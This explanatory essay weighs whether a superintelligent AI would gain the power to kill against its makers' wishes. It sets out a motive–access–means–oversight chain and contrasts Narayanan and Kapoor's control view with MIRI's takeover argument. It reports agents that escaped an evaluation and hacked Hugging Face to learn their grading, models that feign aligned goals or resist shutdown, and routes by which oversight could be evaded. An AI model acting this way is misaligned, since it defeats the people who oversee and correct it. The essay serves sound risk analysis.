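# Would a superintelligent AI gain the power to kill against its creators' wishes?

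## What the question asks

Superintelligence usually means an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including science, strategy and persuasion. Nobody has built one yet. The question is whether such a system would come to control the means to kill very many people, even if the organisation that built it did not want it to. People who study this disagree. Some think that outcome is close to certain. Others answer that an AI, however intelligent, has only the access that people give it or fail to protect. Still others think the answer depends mostly on the goals and incentives that the AI acquires in training.

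### The dispute of September 2026

Specialists had argued about this question for years before it reached a mass audience on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of text. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) printed that line alongside replies from two colleagues. According to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), he expected systems that could soon "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports his complaint that the safety work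 at both companies is inadequate given the pressure around it, though he did not call the work fake. He also said that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to solve alignment (making an AI's goals match what its makers intended) for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Hubinger rates the risk from existing models as low and worries instead about successors that improve themselves, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*.

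Samuel Marks, who runs another of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years, and that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, makes clear that Marks was speaking for himself, not for the company. He thinks nobody yet knows how to align such systems dependably, and that existing techniques can only "nudge" a model towards behaving better. He also pointed to incidents that summer in which models under test hacked into real companies.

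Critics called it hype, a charge already in circulation. In June, The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) quoted David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accusing Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would sideline competitors, and the academic Gary Marcus describing both companies' talk of a slowdown as "pre-IPO marketing". By September Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Coxon replied that he had nothing to gain. He had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That answers the crudest version of the charge in his own case, but not for Hubinger and Marks, who stayed. Motive can't settle the matter anyway, since neither sincerity nor a financial interest determines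 whether someone is right about extinction.

The size of the audience can't settle the question either. Coxon's post passed 150 million views, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four similar warnings from more senior people since 2023, none of which spread nearly as far.

Other critics objected to the warning's content. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, found it vague, with no proof and no particular project that anyone could shut down. Marcus considers cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks but, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, said he knew of no realistic scenario for killing everybody. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about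 human extinction*, that he had "zero concerns" about extinction. The software engineer Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected to the number itself. He argued that no one has observed an AI-caused extinction and no field has a record of predicting one, so "10 percent" is a personal judgement presented as a measurement.

An older survey supports Gold's point. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Nolan reports that the typical answer was 5 percent, but rose to 10 percent when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the second answer should not have been higher than the first. The answers show that many researchers take the danger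 seriously, but they don't establish its size to within a factor of two.

Hubinger was also considering a slightly different question. He estimated the chance of extinction, by any route, within ten years. For an AI to cause extinction by its own choice, somebody has to build a sufficiently powerful system in that time, the system has to gain the means, and then it has to use them. Someone who gives the whole sequence a 10 percent chance must think the second step alone has at least a 10 percent chance, and perhaps a much higher one. But some of Hubinger's 10 percent may cover people using AI to kill, which is a separate question.

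All three men said "could", and none of them wrote that a superintelligence would reliably end up able to kill everyone. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the board of its nonprofit foundation that same week, came closer to saying so. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of ...", and then "most people could die". He expects the loss of control but treats the deaths as possible. The quotations are from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

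### Capability, access and power

Coxon warns that future systems will be able to hack anything and will have power and resources, but does not explain how the first would lead to the second. Most of the disagreement is about that missing step, so it helps to distinguish what a system can do from the power and resources it has.

Capability is what a system can do when somebody gives it a task and the tools for it. Access means the accounts, networks, equipment, funds and people that a system can act through. Power is the ability to change the world in ways that serve many goals, whether through money, machines, people or authority. Killing power, the narrower kind this question concerns, is control of the means to kill very many people, whether or not anyone uses them.

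A brilliant general in solitary confinement has enormous capability and almost no power. She can plan a campaign better than anyone alive, and she would win the war if an army put itself under her command, but she can act only through the guard who brings her meals. A sceptic about AI would say that her talent changes nothing without access to the outside world. Someone who expects a superintelligent AI to gain power would ask how long the guard could hold out if she were also the most persuasive person who has ever lived.

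Killing power differs from takeover and disempowerment. In a takeover, one or more AIs gain control that humans can no longer reverse. In disempowerment, humanity loses the ability to steer its own future, whether or not anyone dies. Several governments have killing power today without ruling the world, so an AI might have it without a takeover. An AI could also take control through money and institutions without commanding any weapons.

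### Four links

One worst case, as a guest described it on the American public television station TPT, goes like this: models train themselves, learn to reject human commands, direct drone swarms or robots, and perhaps decide that their objectives don't require humans. As a story it moves quickly. A good deal has to happen between rejecting a command and directing a drone, because somebody must have connected the model to the drones or else the model must have found its own way in. Spelled out, the path to killing power has four links:

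1. Motive: the AI has a reason to seek power.
2. Access: it obtains accounts, money, machines or human helpers to act through, by grant, by persuasion or by theft.
3. Lethal means: that access is enough to yield something that can kill on a large scale.
4. Failure of oversight: people don't stop it in time. Oversight here covers all the means by which people watch, limit, correct or shut down an AI.

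The question is conditional on somebody building a superintelligence. The computer scientist Cal Newport denies that anyone knows how to do this. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) says such machines are many key innovations away, if they are possible at all. A person who shares his doubt can still ask whether a superintelligence would gain this power if one were built.

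The chance that all four links in the chain hold is the product of the chance that the AI has the motive, the chance that it gains access given the motive, the chance that it has lethal means given both, and the chance that oversight fails given all three. The calculations below assume that these four chances are equal.

| Chance of each link | Chance of all four |
|---|---|
| 99% | 96% |
| 90% | 66% |
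| 56% | 10% |
| 30% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.01% |

So the claim that a superintelligence would reliably gain the power to kill is very demanding. Suppose "reliably" means at least 95 times in 100. Then the steps leading to that power must average almost 99 percent likelihood each. If any one step has only a 50 percent chance of happening, the overall chance is at most 50 percent. Showing that creators would usually keep dangerous equipment out of an AI's reach, and that the AI would usually fail to get it some other way, would refute the claim.

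The same demonstration does little to weaken the claim that such power is a real possibility. To refute that claim, a critic has to show that one of the links has a probability near zero, or that several have low probabilities (the bottom row shows how quickly the total shrinks when modest odds are multiplied). How close to zero the probability must be depends on the stakes. The Axios journalists note that almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten risk from a plane or a nuclear reactor. Few people would board a plane with a 0.8 percent risk either.

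The table simplifies the world in two ways. First, the links aren't independent, so each chance has to be conditional on the links before it. An AI skilled enough to steal access is probably also skilled enough to hide the theft, so anyone who estimates the last link by imagining an ordinary intruder will put it too low. Second, the table describes only one system on one path, and a low chance for one AI doesn't imply a low chance that any AI will ever complete the chain. If companies ran a hundred superintelligences and each had an independent 1 percent chance of completing it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63 percent. The true figure could be far lower, because copies of one model would tend to succeed or fail together.

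### Whose wishes

The words "against its creators' wishes" exclude two large classes of killing. An army that orders an AI to bomb a city has done the killing itself, and a terrorist who gets a model's help in designing a virus has likewise supplied the aim. Many estimates of AI risk include such cases. In their account of researchers' fears, the Axios reporters list people who misuse powerful AI separately from systems that deceive their overseers and resist shutdown. *AI Safety*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, likewise traces the possible destruction of humanity to either misalignment or misuse. The question here concerns misalignment, in which an AI's goals conflict with what its creators intended.

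"Creators" means the organisation that builds and runs the AI. People within an organisation can want different things, as Coxon's resignation shows, and its customers may disagree with it too. In September 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department were in court over safeguards on military use of the company's models. A military that used a model in ways its maker forbade would be acting against the maker's wishes, but people would still be choosing the target. A workable test is whether a human supplied the aim.

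Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose a company gives an AI control of an automated biology laboratory to develop vaccines, and the AI uses it to make a pathogen. By the definition above, the AI arguably had the power to kill from the day the laboratory opened. The company fully consented to the AI having the equipment, but did not understand that this gave it the power to kill. It seems most sensible to count this case as against the company's wishes, because the company would have refused had it understood, even though the AI needed no cunning to get access. Recklessness is similar, because a company that knowingly accepts a 10 percent chance of disaster still does not wish for the disaster.

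### Two older ideas

The dispute rests on two ideas from well before the current generation of AI. The first is about goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could have any amount of that skill and care only about making paperclips. If Bostrom is right, nobody can count on a superintelligence being kind simply because it is intelligent. But the thesis is only about which combinations are possible, and it doesn't show which ones a given training method is likely to produce.

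The other idea, now called instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as resources and survival. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against change, improve themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers took specific steps to prevent it. His example was a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It can't win games if it is switched off, and it can win more of them with more computers, so it has a reason to resist being switched off and to break into other machines. Bostrom stated the idea in general form and claimed that it holds for a wide range of goals and situations, though not all. Mathematicians have since worked out conditions under which versions of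 it hold.

Together these ideas support the motive link. An AI could want power without hating anyone, because power is useful for nearly any goal. The ideas have much less bearing on the other three links. A chess robot with no network connection, for example, has the same reason to break into other machines as one that is online, but no obvious way to do it.

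## The view that power has to be granted

Many sceptics hold that an AI, like the chess robot with no network connection, gains no power from its abilities until somebody connects it to something. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for this view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They call AI normal because they expect it to change society only as fast as people and organisations adopt it, and because they think people can stay in control of it without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor.

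They offer this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They also reject the usual idea of superintelligence, so their view is an awkward fit for a question that assumes one has been built. But most of their argument concerns the barriers between an AI system and the rest of the world. If those barriers hold because of where they are, and not because the system is weak, they might hold against a superintelligence too.

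### Two steps to a loss of control

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects depend on power over one's environment, not on intelligence. They reject the familiar picture of superintelligence, which ranks mice and chimpanzees below humans and AI far above them. Nobody, they argue, has a good definition of intelligence that works across species, let alone a single scale for it. People today can change the planet's climate, which their distant ancestors couldn't do, although the two differ very little in body or brain. The difference lies in accumulated knowledge, tools, and large social organisations such as governments.

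Put this way, the worry about AI has two causal steps. Rising capability gives AI systems more and more power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, so preventing the loss of control means blocking one of the two steps. People who expect superintelligence tend to assume that a capable enough system will get power whatever anyone does, so they work on alignment, which aims to stop a powerful system from using its power against people. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep AI systems from accumulating power.

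One reason is that they don't trust alignment alone to prevent harm. In their main example, which concerns misuse, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't know whether it is for marketing or for stealing passwords, because that information is in the attacker's own software. Good dispositions in the model don't help much there, but mail filters, browser warnings and staff training do, whether a criminal or the AI itself supplied the aim. The great attraction of working on the first step is that a defender who limits what an AI can reach doesn't have to find out its aims. Of the four links set out earlier, the strategy tries to cut access and lethal means but doesn't address motive.

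Narayanan and Kapoor's other reason is about self-improvement. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems". A model might redesign itself many times and still have no bank account, laboratory or authority to sign anything. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a rapid rise in capability amounts to a rapid rise in power.

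This answer is incomplete, though. Only "are" describes the world, while "should be" is a recommendation. External limits consist of software and people, like the imprisoned general's guard, and a very capable system might be good at getting past both. So the view also depends on the assumption that extra capability doesn't help very much against such limits.

### Intelligence before technology

David Chapman makes a related argument from human history in the book *Better without AI*. He complains that writers on AI risk assume superintelligence would bring superpowers, and rarely examine which powers or how they would arise. They usually reason that humans are more powerful than chimpanzees because they are more intelligent, so something more intelligent than humans would be more powerful still. Chapman replies that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees.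 Technologies that made a large difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution rather than a rise in innate intelligence, and the industrial revolution almost certainly didn't need smarter brains either.

This somewhat overstates the history. Long before farming, humans had fire and spears and had spread across most of the world's land, while chimpanzees stayed in Africa. But the main point holds, because brains much like ours existed for a very long time before anyone had a steam engine. Intelligence by itself doesn't produce power on any particular schedule.

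One reply is that culture and tools are themselves products of intelligence. Chimpanzees have had as much time as humans but haven't developed comparable technology. On this reading, the kind of power humans have required intelligence, along with time, large populations and a way of storing what each generation learned. An AI would start with much of that. It learns from the written record that took humans thousands of years to produce, and its makers can run many copies at once.

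Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that much of what organisations know is tacit, so a model can't learn it by reading because nobody has written it down. Tools also have owners, and an AI that designed a power station wouldn't thereby control the electricity, any more than a human engineer does. Chapman's history shows that the chimpanzee comparison is weaker evidence than people take it to be, but not that a system starting from present-day human culture would face a long delay. Chapman himself concludes that the role of intelligence in science and technology is mostly unknown.

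### How people would keep access limited

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives several reasons to expect people to withhold power from a capable machine, even though the machine would be more useful with it. The most general is that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 applications that use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still used decades-old statistical techniques. A sepsis prediction tool from the hospital software company Epic shows why caution is justified. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect sepsis.

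Even outside dangerous work, people adopt new technology slowly. Factories didn't see large productivity gains from electricity until nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around production lines. The essay cites an estimate that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use made up between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours.

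All this concerns typical adopters, which limits its value here. Even if most hospitals, banks and laboratories wait ten years before giving an AI real authority, an AI looking for access needs only one that doesn't wait.

The need to experiment in the real world is a further limit. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took over two decades because they practiced on roads, where a mistake could kill someone. New knowledge about drugs or economic policy likewise has to come from trials on people, and societies won't let anyone scale up such trials very quickly. An AI that needed a new weapon would also face slow physical testing. But part of what slowed the car companies was concern for the people on the road, and an AI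 indifferent to casualties wouldn't share that concern, though it would still need physical equipment for its tests. The need for experiments would also do little to limit an AI that relied on existing weapons and machinery.

Narayanan and Kapoor want to restrict AI through least privilege, a computer security principle under which each person or program gets only the access its task requires. They would combine it with real-time monitoring, actions that people can reverse, and circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a set threshold. They see these measures as a middle course between leaving safety to the model's own alignment and having a human approve every action, and they distrust both extremes. They expect human approval of every action to become rubber-stamping or to lose out to a cheaper and less safe rival.

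On this view, a system would get more access only as it proved itself. Its proponents give the example of a robot sent to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If the robot takes the instruction literally, it may ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners will shut it down and redesign it. It never gets near a position where its literal-mindedness could threaten the world. This is a strong argument against the old story of an AI that destroys humanity by misreading an order, since that AI would have failed many smaller tests first.

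This argument works less well against a system that understands perfectly what its owners want and behaves well until it has enough power to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this is possible and that leading models have already shown some deception, but they call it an engineering problem. They point out that defenders can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect deceit. People who fear superintelligence think that such a system would defeat any such test. A good track record wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both sides expect the system to have one.

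Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main pressure on companies to control their AI, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth buying. They use self-driving cars as an example. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the field. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media went differently, since it is hard to trace a social harm to one product and regulators were slow. They also admit that market forces would offer little protection if a company were so large that its eventual bankruptcy could bring down civilisation too.

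Customers punish only the errors they notice, a limit that the example of the car companies doesn't show. If a misaligned system does its job superbly, customers will see an excellent product and order more of it. Market pressure therefore protects much better against incompetent AI than against competent AI with the wrong goals.

### Would it outwit people?

Narayanan and Kapoor base this view on the claim that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. They grant that in chess the human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they attribute this to speed, which they say matters in few real tasks. In many other tasks, they think, chance limits how well anyone can perform, and people are already close to that limit. They therefore make two testable predictions. AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical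 events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. It also won't meaningfully outperform them at persuading people to act against their own interest.

The forecasting prediction looked likely to hold when it was made. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate over many questions. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecaster's probabilities and the outcomes (counted as 1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101. The models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute projected that they would match superforecasters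 in late 2026.

AI systems appear to have matched superforecasters a little earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions drawn from prediction platforms. The institute cautioned that the results were more consistent with parity than with AI outperforming superforecasters, and that its human forecasts dated from 2024.

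Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticized that comparison. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a stake in the answer, but its objections directly concern the wording of the prediction. The people in the 2024 baseline worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had specified teams. Some of the questions had little to do with geopolitics, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. An earlier model's forecasts had also correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it could see, which suggests the model relied more on copying than on insight. After allowing for the number of forecasters tested, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) later found that no forecaster on the benchmark, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten the price it received, which makes this a criticism of the test.

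The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest that matches the prediction more closely. It compares a team of ten professional human forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question, where zero means a tie and a negative number means the humans won.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
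|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the two teams were equally good, there would be about a 94 percent chance of a gap at least as large as the summer's. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In July, Good Judgment had cited this contest as evidence that people were well ahead.

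Forecasters' opinions of AI have risen as its scores have improved. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) withdrew his judgement from a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. He noted that AI held five of the top ten places in an ongoing Metaculus tournament, though he compared such results to exhibition matches, and he works with a company that builds AI forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further and says that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions. To plan a course of action, an AI would also need to answer conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the odds of a market crash. Alexander regards it as an open problem whether AI's performance extends to these.

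So the prediction has survived to December 2026, but only barely. AI has caught up with trained people but has not clearly passed them, which is consistent both with humans being near the ceiling and with AI still being in the process of overtaking them. The flat result between spring and summer fits the ceiling slightly better, but two seasons are very little evidence. Equal accuracy also doesn't mean AI and people are equal in other respects. A model can do in half an hour the research that would take de Neufville a week, he says, and he names AI's solving of important open mathematical problems as one reason he changed his mind. Those solutions are some evidence against the idea that machines pull ahead only where speed is decisive.

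The prediction about persuasion is harder to score. Narayanan and Kapoor stress the words "against their own self-interest" because many experiments don't test for this. In one experiment they discuss, researchers measured whether a model could get people to believe a claim, or to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do unprompted. Models have beaten humans in experiments of this type. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) studied debates in which nobody had anything to lose by changing their mind. When GPT-4 had some personal details about its opponent, it out-argued human debaters in most of the debates where one side did better.

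Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, came closer to the real condition. People took a quiz in which correct answers earned money, while either a human or a language model tried to talk them into particular answers. The model succeeded more often than the humans, who had a financial incentive to persuade, and when it argued for wrong answers the quiz takers earned less. In one sense the model persuaded people to act against their self-interest, though the stakes were small and the quiz takers didn't realize they were doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that their prediction is about people who knowingly sacrifice their interests. The distinction matters less for someone guarding a laboratory, since a guard who wrongly believes that a visitor has permission will still open the door.

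People have also harmed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, and some of these cases have ended in suicide. These cases show that the influence can be severe, but not that it exceeds what a skilled human manipulator could do, which is what the prediction is about. The strong form of the prediction remains untested, and no ethics committee would approve an experiment that asked people to risk their lives or careers.

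It may also matter less than it seems. An AI could recruit helpers by paying them or offering them work that looked legitimate, without having to talk anyone into self-sacrifice. It could also approach thousands of people and keep the few who agreed.

### What changed in 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 did the most to change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. Other incidents came to light afterwards. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), published on 14 September in response, sets out what they now think they got wrong.

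Above all, they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions to control their systems. They had also paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model. And they had underplayed what researchers call jaggedness, the unevenness of AI's abilities across kinds of work, and so underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single field such as hacking. They now think it plausible that better agents will give attackers the advantage in cybersecurity, and they want urgent action to address this.

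These are substantial concessions. In the 2025 argument, nearly all the safeguards applied at deployment, when a system's access would depend on cautious buyers, regulators and its record of reliability. Agents that broke out during a test did so before any customer had tried them or any regulator had approved them for anything consequential. The incidents also count against the expectation that self-interest would make companies careful, since some of the richest and most closely watched firms in the industry had skipped precautions that were already available.

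Kapoor and Narayanan nevertheless keep the core of their position. They say known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, so it resulted from neglect and doesn't show that control is impossible. They still think an extra dollar does more good when spent on control than on alignment, and they still reject the assumption that an AI outside its makers' control is inherently catastrophic. They would handle such an AI by identifying each specific danger and building defences against it. They also think the incidents support their claim that dangerous behaviour will appear early, while it is still fairly harmless.

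In 2025 they thought that people could remain in control without technical breakthroughs, but a year later they think control depends on research that nobody has done yet. They disagree with security specialists who regard the whole affair as a failure to apply 30-year-old methods. They say that controlling AI agents is an unsolved problem, and that it will stay feasible as agents improve only if companies and governments invest in it. They want more research, usable tools based on what researchers already know, legal liability for what a company's agents do, and standards for how AI companies run themselves. They describe themselves as "cautiously optimistic".

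### The military exception

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their Knight First Amendment Institute essay on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and dynamics that need a separate analysis. That is reasonable for an essay about the economy, but the exclusion may be the most important point in the essay for a question about killing. Armed forces own most of the world's equipment for killing many people, so the argument leaves out the most direct route to killing power.

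The reasoning doesn't transfer easily to military AI, either. Market discipline works through customers who can go elsewhere and courts that can award damages, and neither constrains an army at war very much. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that countries never raced to build nuclear reactors the way they raced to build nuclear weapons, partly because a reactor accident harms the country that owns the reactor. They use the contrast to argue that civilian AI won't set off a race between countries to cut corners on safety, but the same contrast implies that military AI might. In 2026 they listed military AI among the specific risks that need their own defences, but didn't claim that their framework already supplies those defences.

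Only civilian threats remain within the argument's scope, such as an AI that might attack infrastructure through computer networks or obtain the materials for a pathogen. They propose defending against these at the target and at the supplier, which for biological weapons means screening what people buy.

### What has to be true

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research can help to find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The real odds were either 0 or 100 percent, and better measurements later settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor are arguing against expecting a superintelligence to gain the power to kill, but they don't claim that it couldn't.

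On this view, creators need only withhold dangerous access, and defeat attempts to get around their restrictions, most of the time. People who hold it can doubt that companies are wise, but they have to believe that customers, courts and regulators will make companies careful before a system arrives that can exploit their carelessness. As of the summer of 2026, they had not yet done so.

Dismissing the danger altogether requires assuming much more. Every organisation able to run a superintelligence, including armies, would have to restrict it from the first day of testing. The restrictions would have to withstand theft and persuasion by a system that is, by definition, better at both than any human attacker. Oversight would also have to keep improving as fast as the systems do, which would take money that the companies weren't spending on it when their agents escaped.

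## The view that a superintelligence would take power almost regardless

People who regard disaster as close to certain can agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that the limits on an AI's power lie mostly outside the machine, but they don't expect those limits to hold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has argued this for many years and sets out its reasons in *The Problem* (2024). Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares made the same case to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

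MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond soon and aggressively. That estimate allows for the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence, or that one gains the power to kill and doesn't use it. So they must think a superintelligence, once built, has at least a 90 percent chance of gaining that power. If the four links set out earlier are equally likely to hold, each must have a chance of more than 97 percent.

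### From human level to a decisive advantage

The argument begins with the claim that AI won't stall at human ability. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can often add computing power just by connecting more chips, whereas the birth canal limited the size of human brains. MIRI also cites the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never having beaten even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best.

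MIRI adds that once AI can do something at all, it very soon far surpasses every human at it. In a discussion of *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong, a critic replied that this was false of chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming. A defender conceded that the passage was hyperbole and suggested saying instead that humans usually can't compete for more than a few years after AI becomes competitive with professionals.

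The weaker claim still rules out a ceiling at human level, but it allows for AIs of roughly human ability to exist for several years before a superintelligence does. People could use those AIs for safety research and defence. The critic thought that three such years would make a takeover about three times less likely. That would reduce MIRI's estimate from 90 percent to 30 percent, which is still a terrible risk but far from certain.

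MIRI next argues that a superintelligence would pursue goals, because solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. A system that can finish a large engineering project has to find ways around obstacles and keep going when a plan fails. The chess program Stockfish does this without hating its opponent or feeling anything. Yudkowsky and Soares say of a mind trained to succeed that "it is being trained to want", a line quoted in Lawfare's review of the book. Such a system would also treat people who try to correct it or switch it off as obstacles.

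Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that a system can tend to bring about an outcome without taking every opportunity to do so. She imagines a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", and would never look for money or more computers. She also expects buyers to avoid relentless maximisers if these cause trouble, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules. A superintelligence has to plan well in unfamiliar situations, so it could hardly be a bundle of reflexes. But her broader point still holds, because a system that can plan around any obstacle need not do so without limit.

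The goals would also be the wrong ones, according to MIRI. Engineers train a modern AI by automatically adjusting a neural network until its behaviour scores well. They don't write its goals into it, and quite different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training. Similarly, humans evolved a taste for sugar and fat when it led them to eat healthily, and later invented junk food to satisfy it. "You don't get what you train for," Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking. MIRI doesn't think testing can solve this, because an AI with no chance of taking over has good reason to behave well whatever its goals are.

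Grace thinks the errors in an AI's values might be small. Image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose when they draw a face. An AI that learned human values equally well might differ from its makers no more than people differ from one another. She makes an exception for an AI that understands its situation and only pretends to share its makers' goals, because its real goals could be almost anything. MIRI's high estimate therefore holds only if training often produces AIs that pretend in this way, or captures human values much less accurately than it captures faces.

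### Speed, copies and many attempts

The last step in the argument is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would defeat humanity. MIRI asks readers to picture it as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people, and so do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI expects the superintelligence to win for the same reason that a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one.

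Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects a much smaller speedup. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes a powerful AI that works at 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world may slow it further. The gap between the two estimates may not matter much in practice. Suppose a weapon takes people ten years to develop, nine spent thinking and one waiting for experiments. Thinking 100 times faster would cut the total to about thirteen months, and thinking 10,000 times faster would save only one more month.

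So the outcome depends almost entirely on how much an AI could reduce the waiting. MIRI argues that a fast-thinking AI would work like the designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run simulations because real tests are slow and expensive. It also expects a superintelligence to favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which can run experiments much faster than large equipment can. These methods could plausibly shorten the waiting for some technologies, but nobody knows how much testing they would save on a new one.

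AI can also copy itself. Amodei notes that the computers used to train a model could afterwards run millions of copies of it, each working on its own task. Each copy would be an expert from the start, whereas a human expert takes decades to train. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs no cleverer than people could be dangerous simply because there were so many of them. The copies need computers, though, and at first those belong to the creators. Copying lets an AI do more with the access it already has, but to run copies its creators don't know about, it must first get hold of other computers.

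This view also rests on the range of things an AI could try. Karnofsky borrows a list from Bostrom that includes hacking, manipulating people, generating wealth and doing its own research on better AI. MIRI says that people could foresee a hundred kinds of attack and still have covered only a small fraction of the possibilities. It adds that an AI could prepare many takeover attempts at once and that only one has to work.

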